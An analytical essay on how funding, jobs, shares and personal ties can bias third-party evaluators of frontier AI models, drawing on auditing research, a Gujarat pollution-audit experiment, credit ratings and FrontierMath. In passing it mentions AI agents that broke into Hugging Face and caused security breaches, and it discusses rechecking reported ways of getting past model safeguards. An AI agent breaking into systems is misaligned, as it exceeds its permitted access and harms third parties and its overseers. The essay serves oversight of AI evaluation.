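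Moore and colleagues also found that people are more willing to approve somebody else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. They therefore want auditors to make their own assessments instead of ratifying the client's. An AI evaluator reviewing a developer's risk assessment could similarly write down its own estimate of the risk before reading the developer's.

It is less certain how much these pressures affect real audits. Smith School of Business' *Auditors Dilemma* describes a quasi-experiment in which highly experienced auditors gave aggressive accounting less scrutiny when the client or their own firm pressured them. But Moore and colleagues concede that there is only indirect evidence that the client's power to hire and fire auditors lowers audit quality, and that researchers dispute whether consulting fees bias auditors. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein had gone further in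 *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997), calling impartiality impossible under the arrangements of the time.

If bias is unconscious, *p* and *F* deter evaluators much less, because evaluators who think they are being honest do not expect to be caught. Removing their stake in the result should work better than threatening a penalty. Moore and colleagues propose barring audit firms from selling other services and barring everyone involved in an audit from taking a job with the client. Under their proposal, a client would hire each firm for a fixed term, perhaps five years, could not dismiss it during that term, and would then have to switch to a different firm. They admit that studies disagree on whether rotating firms improves audits. As an alternative, they mention a proposal that companies buy insurance against errors in their accounts and that the insurers hire the auditors,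 since an insurer would lose money on a lenient audit.

Disclosure alone does not remove the bias and can make it worse. Moore and colleagues cite research suggesting that advisers may be more willing to give biased advice once the recipient knows about their conflict of interest. Recipients are also bad at correcting for the bias, even when they try. So disclosure gives readers a better idea of *c* but may also raise it. Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but ask only for disclosure from the rest of the team.

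### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that changing auditors' incentives can change their reports comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator of the state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the state already required auditors to hold a certificate, which they could lose for false reports, and barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

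The safeguards did not work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93% of ordinary plants as within the legal limit, and placed 73% in a narrow band just below it. When independent engineers measured the same pollutant at the same plants, 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

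The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, about half of them chosen at random for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these repeat measurements back-checks.
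- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some remained, and suspiciously many readings were still just below the limit. The audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported compliance less often at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the scheme.

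Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. The average depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks the fall to 0.11, so the effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on honesty.

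### Which part of the package worked

In terms of the condition above, random assignment and the central pool lowered *k*, back-checks raised *p*, and pay for accuracy raised *R*. The higher fee may have raised *F*, because auditors had more to lose if the scheme dropped them. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, so every treated plant got the whole package, and the experiment cannot show which part caused the effect.

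They also doubt that the parts of the reform would work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, they could shop for a lenient one even with a central pool, and auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the back-checks. Assigning auditors would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking measurements. The Gujarat results therefore do not prove that pooled funding alone makes evaluators honest.

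The evidence on the individual parts of the treatment is weaker. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy, the pollution they reported at treated plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This comparison was not randomised, and it is valid only if nothing else changed for the treated plants then. Auditors also reported more accurately at ordinary plants that had recently been back-checked, which suggests that the risk of a check improves accuracy on its own.

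### How far the result carries over to AI

A back-check needs something measurable and an instrument to measure it. An engineer can return to the same chimney ten days later and repeat the same procedure. Similarly, a second team can recheck some AI results by rerunning a fixed set of questions or trying a reported method of getting past a model's safeguards, if the developer has kept the same version of the model available. But there is no instrument for checking a judgement that a model is unlikely to deceive its users, or that a company's overall risk is low. Two honest evaluators could disagree about either, and paying them when they agree might only teach each to guess what the other will write.

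A regulator could plant a known flaw in a model and see whether the evaluator reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which the principal secretly changes something and checks whether the agent reports it. For AI, this would be a good test of skill but a poorer test of honesty, unless the evaluator believed that the flaw was real and that a developer badly wanted it hidden.

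Gujarat also had more auditors to choose from. In the first year 42 audit firms worked there, while only a handful of organisations can test the most advanced AI systems, so a random draw would often pick the same ones. A new evaluator also needs time to learn a company's systems. For cases like this Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year, but longer assignments give an evaluator more time to become accommodating. Gujarat's plants also risked closure if they refused an audit, while a developer in a voluntary scheme can decline an evaluator it does not want.

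The kind of dishonesty may matter most. Readings that cluster just below a limit, sold for less than the cost of taking them, look fabricated. The Gujarat results are therefore strong evidence that better incentives reduce deliberate false reporting, and they count against a sweeping claim that auditors cannot be impartial. They are much weaker evidence about evaluators who want to tell the truth but slowly come to share a company's outlook, which is probably the more likely problem at a non-profit whose staff joined because they worry about AI.

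### Who could collude with whom

Developer and evaluator are the obvious pair, but other parties can also spoil a result, in some cases without any agreement.

| Parties | What connects them | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and evaluator | Fees, jobs, access to the next model | The evaluator omits or softens findings, or agrees not to look |
| Developer and compute provider | Computing contracts, shares | The provider keeps quiet about a swapped model or leaked test questions |
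| Competing evaluators | The wish to be chosen | Each offers a cheaper, narrower or milder evaluation |
| Rival developers with stakes in one evaluator | Shared ownership | The evaluator goes easy on its owners and is harsh to everyone else |
| Regulator and developer | Reliance on the company's information, national ambitions | The regulator accepts weak evidence or does not act on strong evidence |
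| Evaluator and back-checker | Membership of the same small profession | Neither reports the other's mistakes |

A compute provider could be a useful witness, because it may know which programs ran on its machines and when. But some large cloud companies own shares in the developers they supply. A shareholder gains from the developer's concealment without any secret payment, and its *k* is at least the fraction of the developer it owns. With a 10% stake, a concealment worth $50 million to the developer is worth $5 million to the provider. The same applies to an evaluator that holds shares.

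Competing evaluators each know that the developer can go elsewhere. Even if they never speak to each other, the result may be what happened to audit prices in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. In Laffont and Martimort's model, competition can help because the firm faces all of its regulators and cannot choose the mildest. Using several evaluators is therefore a safeguard only if the developer cannot choose among them.

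Rival developers who jointly own an evaluator may all prefer mild reports, even though each would like the evaluator to be hard on the others. If they expect further evaluations, each has a reason to hold back, because a company that pushes for a damaging report on a competitor this year can expect the same treatment next year. The conflict is simpler when a single developer has a stake, as Anthropic does in Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Other developers might reasonably object to Goodfire evaluating them, and the public might object to it evaluating Anthropic.

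## Who pays for the evaluation

A payer's influence over an evaluator depends mostly on what the payer can still take away. A contract up for renewal next month gives the payer much more influence than money it has already paid. The table shows typical arrangements, though a contract or a law can change any of them.

| Who pays | What the payer can withdraw | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, through a fee | The next contract and any unpaid part of this one | Weeks or months |
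| Developer, through free model use | The account or its credits | At once, unless a contract guarantees them |
| Foundation or private donor | The next grant, and sometimes later instalments | Often a year or more |
| Government | The budget or the contract | Usually at the next yearly budget |
| Several developers, through a common fund | The fund can withhold the next assignment, and each developer its contribution | Whatever the fund's rules allow |
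| Customers or insurers | Fees and subscriptions | At renewal, often yearly |

Savings give an evaluator time to look for another donor if it loses one. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that the revenue of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its assets had dropped to $6.5 million. At that rate of spending, it could have operated for about two more years with no income. An evaluator with two months of savings would be under much more pressure to please whoever pays it.

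### Who pays at present

The broadest evidence comes from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It covers 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and the tests that informed its release. The study lists all 519 evaluations that the cards cite and matches each to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders.

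Developers did 68% of the evaluations, and others did the remaining 166 or so. The same few outside evaluators work with several developers, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate. A small group of foundations, companies and governments provides most of the funding. This concentration is significantly higher than chance alone would produce.

The study omits evaluations that developers did not mention and funding that nobody disclosed. It also counts a quick automated test the same as weeks of expert work. Chance is a weak comparison, because donors specialise and funding in any small field is probably more concentrated than a random draw. The study is good evidence that outside evaluators depend on few sources of money, but it does not measure whether this affected their findings.

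### Fees from the developer

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment, subsidised model use or both. Some assessors decline it. OpenAI never makes payment depend on the result, but an assessor may still hope for another contract. The sample contract terms OpenAI has published make the agreement itself confidential, so an assessor bound by them might need OpenAI's permission to tell readers how much it was paid.

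Legislation could make developer payment more common. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes Illinois' SB 315 as requiring large developers to "annually retain a third party" for an independent audit of their compliance with the law. A developer covered by the law can't stop buying audits, but the wording appears to let it choose and pay its auditor. Gujarat had much the same arrangement before its experiment moved payment to a central pool.

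### METR and the question of free tokens

METR has taken no money from AI companies. The supporters it lists include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the British AI Security Institute. It also earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. It cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. In an earlier fundraising appeal, when the policy was looser, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding.

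The stricter rule has not stopped METR from raising money. In August 2026, METR announced on its *Updates* page that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. METR could survive the loss of any one donor if none of them promised most of this money.

AI companies give METR free tokens, which it calls "significant" and uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Whether these tokens count as funding depends on what METR would do without them. An outsider cannot buy the use of an unreleased model, so tokens for testing one are a form of access rather than funding. It would also be odd for a developer to charge an evaluator for examining its product. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar arrangement, in which Transluce takes no payment but OpenAI covers computing, devices and desk space.

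Tokens for engineering are different. If METR's programmers write code with a company's public model, free tokens save METR money, because it would otherwise have to buy them or something similar. Tokens for general research on public models are closer to this case than to the first. Barnes herself gave free model access as an example of METR's conflicting incentives. METR therefore takes no money from AI companies, but the companies do subsidise it, and they could presumably stop much faster than a foundation could.

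Readers need to know what the tokens are worth to judge how much this matters. METR could publish their value at list prices, broken down by company and use. It could also pay for the tokens it uses for engineering, so that the only free tokens left would be those no evaluator can buy.

### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Besides criticising evaluators' links to effective altruism, Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that set up organisations presenting themselves as independent evaluators. He doubts that putting a non-profit between an investor and an evaluator removes the investor's influence, and asks how people would feel about a similar funding arrangement in the oil or tobacco industry. He also complains that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

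Jaan Tallinn, one such donor, was an early investor in Anthropic and is the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. METR has received some of its donations on the fund's recommendation.

Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that some of the billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. This is only a partial answer, because although the donor no longer gets richer when the shares rise, the charity that holds them has more to spend. Bak-Coleman responds that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions, and that the public has to be able to trust it.

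Alexander Berger, who runs the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), defends philanthropic funding on more practical grounds. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes an interview in which he argued that governments move too slowly to build safeguards for AI and that the companies should not regulate themselves, so philanthropy has a natural role until regulators are ready. His foundation gave Redwood about $36.6 million in late 2025. Redwood's chief scientist later spent six days at OpenAI with two METR researchers, investigating the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Berger's argument is a good reason to want philanthropic money in the field, but it does not show that the evaluators who receive it are independent.

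A rough calculation is more reassuring. If a donor owns 1% of a developer, and hiding a fault is worth $50 million to that developer, the donor's share is $0.5 million. A donor who cared mainly about that sum would be unlikely to give tens of millions to the people looking for faults. The donor would also have to learn of the finding before publication and put pressure on the evaluator, which leaves evidence. As with other safeguards, this is less reassuring for the most serious faults.

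Donors have more influence over which evaluators exist. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress and tests AI models, lists its donors on its *Funders* page. The donations of $70,000 or more that are listed with amounts total about $50 million since 2022, and roughly 96% of that came from Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI also earns money from contracts, so Coefficient Giving's share of its total income is lower. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its staff are involved in or have close personal ties to organisations and communities that benefit from its grants. A researcher who wanted to study risks that this circle considers unimportant might never get the money to start, and there would be no suppressed finding to show that the work was missing.

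Coefficient Giving's money has come overwhelmingly from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, but Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. TNW points out that a fall in AI shares would then also reduce the budget for examining AI companies. Many donors could leave at the same time, so having several would protect an evaluator less than it appears to.

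Some of the new money will also come from sources with closer ties to the developers. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the OpenAI Foundation, which funds work on the safety of AI models, owns a large stake in OpenAI, and an OpenAI co-founder runs the team responsible for this funding. A grant from the foundation would formally be philanthropy, but the foundation would have an obvious interest in the result of any test of OpenAI's models. METR's ban on donations from company employees would stop a direct gift from an Anthropic engineer. It is less clear how the ban applies if the engineer gives to a pooled fund that later decides independently to fund METR.

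### Goodfire's investors and suitors

Goodfire is a commercial company, so it has investors and may one day be sold. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named it as one of four assessors, alongside Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake, if Anthropic still holds it, but would still allow the assessment. He contrasts this with the rules of two American heart associations, under which an expert with ties to a competing drug maker may join a discussion but may not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. The public announcements do not say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

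OpenAI has also been interested in buying Goodfire. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand the security breaches its agents had caused. Unlike an investor, who can't take back money already paid for shares, a possible buyer can always walk away. If a harsh report made a $5 billion sale even one percentage point less likely, it would cost Goodfire's owners $50 million on average, probably far more than any fee for the assessment.

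Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which suggests that its owners were not simply looking for a sale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is more struck that the job looks a lot like contract work, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings. That seems right, and it makes the conflicts of interest less harmful, because a company that hires an expert to debug its models wants to hear about the bugs. The conflicts would matter much more if OpenAI publicly cited Goodfire's work as evidence that its models are safe.

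### FrontierMath

FrontierMath shows what can happen when a developer's payment stays secret. Epoch AI presented this set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems in November 2024, and more than 60 mathematicians helped write it. The best models at the time solved about 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%.

On the same day, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. In January 2025 it emerged that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch AI's contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI's leaders apologised and conceded that they should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians.

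There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it solved about 10% of the problems, but this was a different version of the model, with less computing time and a somewhat different set of questions. The secrecy had given outsiders a reason to wonder whether OpenAI's 25% score was inflated, and they had no good way to check.

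Epoch AI now publishes a list of its dealings with AI companies and commits to disclosing all industry sponsorship and data access agreements. Before taking on a project, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it can publish. Some later FrontierMath work had other funders, including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences. Epoch AI still works for OpenAI, which appears on the 2026 list for an audit of FrontierMath's data. The list gives no amounts for company contracts and may omit those under $30,000, so readers can't tell how large these ties are. Epoch AI also discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, which gives it a small stake in the industry's success.

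### Governments, customers and insurers

Governments can build evaluations themselves, hire contractors or give grants, as *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* sets out. Public money does not depend on a developer's goodwill, but a new government can change priorities or cut the budget. Berger pointed out that the British and American institutes have struggled to retain staff.

If customers paid for evaluations, the evaluator would work for the people a bad system would hurt. But once anyone publishes a result, other customers can read it for free, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Limiting the report to subscribers would solve this problem, but the public couldn't read it. Customers also have no power to obtain an unreleased model.

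Insurers would have a stronger motive to want strict evaluations, since lenient ones would cost them money. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest that insurers could offer much lower premiums to companies that undergo credible outside assessments. They admit that this is harder for AI than for cars, since a single failure could cause damage around the world, and they think it would need strong liability laws. A developer that does not expect to pay for the harm it causes has little reason to insure against it.

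### What happened to credit ratings

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors originally paid for the ratings. In the early 1970s the large agencies began to charge the companies that issue the bonds. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it too easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

Moody's started charging issuers instead of investors in 1970 and Standard & Poor's did so in 1974, so for a few years the two agencies rated the same bonds but were paid by different parties. Jiang, Stanford and Xie, in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), found that Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors paid it. After it switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise occurred only in bonds where the agency could expect higher fees or where the issuer's credit was weaker, which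 are the cases where bias would be most tempting. This pattern is hard to explain as a general improvement in information.

The 2008 financial crisis showed how much damage lenient ratings can do. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The way rating agencies were paid was only one cause, since their models also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide.

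This is fairly strong evidence against letting developers both choose and pay their evaluators. AI evaluators may even face less discipline than rating agencies, because a bond default embarrasses whoever rated the bond, while a hidden flaw in a model may cause no visible harm for years. Having users pay does not remove all bias either, because an investor who already owns a bond may not welcome a downgrade.

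### A common fund and who would govern it

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They put that spending at $19 billion to $100 billion per company, so each would pay about $10 million to $50 million, and the amount would grow with the industry. Philanthropists could also contribute to the fund.

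A shared fund would weaken each developer's influence over an evaluator without removing it. Suppose five developers each contribute $30 million and one evaluator receives a tenth of the total, or $15 million. If an angry developer leaves and the fund cuts all its payments in proportion, the evaluator loses $3 million, or a fifth of its income from the fund. If that developer had been its only client, it would have lost everything. But the five developers share an interest in mild reports, and if they all leave together, the evaluator is no better off than it would be with a single client.

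Much therefore depends on who runs the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run it, with input from industry and civil society. They cite as a precedent the Meridian Institute, which initially ran the AI Safety Fund, a smaller pool of money for safety research. They also want the fund to decide who qualifies as an independent assessor, approve methods, rotate assessors who work with a single company, and offer a protected channel for reporting interference.

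These powers would make the fund's board very influential. A board that favoured the companies could exclude a critical evaluator by changing the entry requirements, without any individual developer having to threaten anyone. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, to bring together the founding members and provide the first money. That may be the quickest way to start, but it would let the companies shape the rules before anyone else joins. A government-appointed board would answer to politicians, and a board of philanthropists would face Bak-Coleman's objection.

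A board with a majority of members who have no ties to developers seems the best compromise. Members should serve fixed terms, and the board should publish its reasons for each assignment. Companies should commit to contributions for several years, so that none can stop paying after a bad report. Developers would also have to accept the assessor they are given, as the Gujarat plants did, because the fund that pays an evaluator cannot force a developer to give that evaluator access. A voluntary scheme is unlikely to secure all of this. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would have assigned agencies to rate certain securities, but the final law only ordered a study of the idea, and regulators never created the board.

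## Jobs, shares and personal ties

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money may still employ people with ties to that developer. A tester may have worked for the developer last year, own some of its shares or be married to one of its managers. Because these conflicts of interest are personal, the evaluator can often deal with one by giving the work to someone else, but that doesn't help when the whole organisation depends on a single donor.

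Evaluators can choose between four kinds of rule for handling a tie. A bar forbids the tie. Recusal lets people keep the tie but takes them off any work it affects. A cooling-off period makes people wait between two jobs. Disclosure leaves the tie in place and only tells the reader about it. The table gives the rule that seems to suit each tie best, and what that rule would miss even if everyone obeyed it.

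| Tie to the developer | Suitable rule | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| Current job | Bar | Informal or unpaid advice |
| Recent job | Cooling-off period, and recusal from anything the person helped to build | Loyalty or resentment that outlasts the period |
| Job offer, or talks about one | Recusal from the day talks begin | Hopes that the person keeps private |
| Consulting | As for a recent job | Confidential contracts |
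| Shares | Bar, with a duty to sell | Shares in other companies that depend on the developer |
| Partner or close relative at the developer | Recusal | New or secret relationships |
| Friendship | Disclosure, or recusal for close friends | Friendships that nobody thinks to mention |
| Shared offices | Separate offices | Contact everywhere else |
| Shared ideology | Disclosure of affiliations, and a second team with other views | Convictions without any affiliation |

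Shares are easier to check than jobs or personal ties. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) provides for recusing anyone with a financial interest in the organisation being evaluated.

The prospect of a job with the developer can tempt a tester much more than owning its shares. In an invented example, one tester owns $1 million of the developer's shares, and a harsh report would lower their value by 1%, costing the tester $10,000. Another tester earns $300,000 a year and is discussing a job with the developer that pays $1.2 million, or an extra $3.6 million over four years. If a harsh report made an offer ten percentage points less likely, it would cost this tester $360,000 on average. The prospect of a job could also encourage harsh reports, because developers like to hire people who are good at finding faults. But a clever attack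 on a model probably impresses a future employer more than a conclusion that the company as a whole is unsafe.

### The rules for financial auditors

American securities rules for financial auditors (17 C.F.R. 210.2-01) combine the reasonable-investor test described earlier with a list of specific bans. Many apply to "covered persons", who include the audit team, the managers above it and the partners in the lead partner's office. Covered persons, their spouses and their dependants may not directly own any of the client's shares. A covered person's close relatives, including parents, adult children and siblings, may not hold a job with influence over the client's accounts.

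The rules also cover moves between the audit firm and the client. People who join the firm from the client may not work on the audit of any period in which the client employed them. If a member of the audit team takes a senior financial job at the client too soon, usually within about a year, the firm no longer counts as independent. The securities rules do not specifically ban job talks, but the American accountants' professional code requires a team member who is considering a job with the client to tell the firm and stop working on the audit until the talks are over.

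| Tie | US financial auditors | AEF-1 | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current job | Bar | A specific question | Bar |
| Past job | No work on periods spent at the client | General duty to disclose relevant conflicts | Cooling-off period |
| Later job | About a year's wait for senior financial posts | General duty to disclose | Cooling-off period |
| Job talks | Recusal, under the professional code | General duty to disclose | No specific rule |
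| Shares | Bar for covered persons, spouses and dependants | Disclosure | Bar on direct holdings for lead auditors, disclosure for the rest |

The proposal by Brundage and colleagues is laxer on shares than the financial rules, because it bars only lead auditors from holding them directly. This seems too narrow for AI evaluation. A junior tester may be the only person who reads a particular transcript, and the lead auditor cannot report a problem that the tester left out. Extending the ban to the whole team would be a small burden. Some of the people the rules would bind helped write them, since several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

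The ban should also cover owning shares, because someone who is only barred from trading still gains when the price rises. Former employees of developers often own shares that they received as pay, and a two-year wait doesn't change this unless they also have to sell. Coefficient Giving prohibits its staff from trading in companies on a restricted list, and treats bets on prediction markets as personal investments, alongside individual stocks. Evaluators could copy the rule on bets, since they may learn about an unreleased model before anyone else.

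### Bak-Coleman's case against AEF-1

After Bak-Coleman's first post on the AI Evaluator Forum, people involved with the Forum pointed him to AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* page dates to December 2025. His second post, on 3 December 2026, lists what he considers loopholes in AEF-1. He complains that it is about 19 pages long and cites almost none of the large literature on conflicts of interest. The equivalent policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is about a page long.

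Bak-Coleman's most concrete objection is that AEF-1's questions cover only current employment. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred within the 48 months before submission. He gives three cases in which he thinks better questions would have led to disclosure or recusal.

The most serious conflict involved the evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic during METR's November assessment. Bak-Coleman cites the disclosure section of METR's own report for this, so METR did disclose the conflict, despite the "No" on the checklist. Under the accountants' code, however, the evaluator would have had to leave the assessment. According to the policy text that Bak-Coleman quotes, METR's staff apply its reasonable-outsider test by writing down the full details of the conflict and the person's contribution, then asking whether an outsider who read this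 would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

Many reasonable outsiders would doubt the report's independence unless the evaluator had little to do with its conclusions. Because of the redactions in METR's report, readers also had to rely on the evaluators' judgement more than usual. Bak-Coleman calls the report a "pre-IPO assessment", meaning it came before Anthropic's first public sale of shares. At such a time, the company would particularly want a mild report, and a new employee's shares could soon be worth a lot.

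The second case involves Luke Hewitt, who advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to the GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on how models, including GPT-4o, behave in conversations about mental health. Auditors may not review periods when they worked at the client, which suggests that nobody should evaluate an AI model they helped to release. But persuasion and mental health are different subjects, and Hewitt was a consultant, so disclosure might have been enough.

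Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, where he is now on the technical staff. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, credits him under "Evaluations and infrastructure". According to Bak-Coleman, the report's AEF-1 checklist does not show his earlier job. An auditor in his position, having left the client before the period under review, could probably have done the same work, but *PNAS* would have required disclosure. None of the three cases is evidence that a tie changed a finding, and a former employee can be biased against the company just as easily as in its favour.

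Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 doesn't deal strictly enough with ties to family and friends. In an invented example, a man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves to found an evaluation organisation, and then assesses the company. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on the checklist would catch this. The auditors' rules would catch only some versions of it, because their ban on owning shares normally extends only to spouses and dependants. It applies to a sister only if she owns more than 5% of the client or controls it. Even rules that have been used for decades don't cover every case, so a more general test is needed for the rest.

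AEF-1 imposes a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, and the Forum could fairly reply that this covers job talks, past jobs and relatives. The open letter it published in September 2026 goes further by calling on evaluators to "disclose and mitigate" conflicts. But under a general duty, the person with the conflict decides whether it is relevant, and people are bad at judging their own conflicts. Bak-Coleman is right that specific questions work better. Adding questions about paid work in the past four years, talks about future work, and relatives at the company would make the checklist only slightly longer.

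### Spouses, friends and a shared office

The investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face led to a dispute about an investigator's marriage. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended.

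The auditors' rules, if they applied, would bar a director's spouse from taking part in an audit of the company, but there would not automatically be a breach if the director was appointed after the audited period. The spokesperson's answer leaves open whether Christiano and OpenAI were already discussing the seat during the investigation. Such discussions would raise the same problem as job talks. METR has since become one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, and the investigator should stay out of that work for as long as Christiano is on the board.

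Friendship is harder to regulate. METR says that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, but not how many staff have such ties, how close the ties are or what those staff work on. Gyges's comparison with accountants is fair for the closest ties. In 2016 the accounting firm Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle American charges over two audit partners. One had a romantic relationship with a client's finance executive, and the other had become too close a friend of a client's chief financial officer. No rule specifically banned friendship, so the regulator relied on the general test. But ordinary friendships within a profession don't usually disqualify an auditor.

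Gyges also wants the evaluator's managers to be free of such ties, as the auditors' rules partly require. His main example is Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR thanked Karnofsky in some of its early work, and several prominent METR employees previously held senior roles at Coefficient Giving. A list of forbidden relatives would not cover ties this indirect, and how much influence they have is unclear. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. This is a good idea because METR currently decides for itself what a reasonable outsider would think.

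The shared research centre, Constellation, is a simpler problem because METR could move out or ask for separate space. It would lose some useful informal contact with people who know how the companies work, and the friendships would remain. But METR's staff would no longer have daily contact with some of the people they assess, and METR would have one less arrangement to explain.

### Effective altruism

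Believing that AI could cause a catastrophe is not the same kind of conflict of interest as owning shares, because the believer doesn't get richer if a test goes badly. A rule against the belief would exclude many people who have spent years studying the danger, and to be fair it would also have to exclude people who think the danger is imaginary.

The social network around effective altruism is a more reasonable worry. One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. Hedley has been a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, a research fellow at a Georgetown University centre, and a programme director at Longview Philanthropy, which also supports METR. In such a network, an evaluator's friends may include a future employer, a future donor and the safety staff of the company under test. A report that annoys one of them could damage the evaluator's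 standing with the others, even if nobody holds any shares.

Some White House officials and AI executives also consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies, according to Curi. The alternatives have ties too. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for paying clients. Anthropic has taken on the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and Accenture also has a large business helping its clients use Anthropic's models. Accenture may have few personal ties at Constellation, but the AI Evaluator Forum says embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer.

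In its letter, the Forum asks developers to admit several evaluation organisations with different viewpoints and to encourage them to report where their conclusions differ. This is a better remedy than excluding people for their views. If an evaluator with roots in effective altruism and one without independently reach the same conclusion about a model, their beliefs are unlikely to be the reason.

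### Would strict rules leave nobody competent?

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading developers are well suited to evaluating models. This is a serious argument, because evaluation teams can be small. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35 and believes only a small fraction work directly on evaluations. Losing two or three experts could ruin an assessment.

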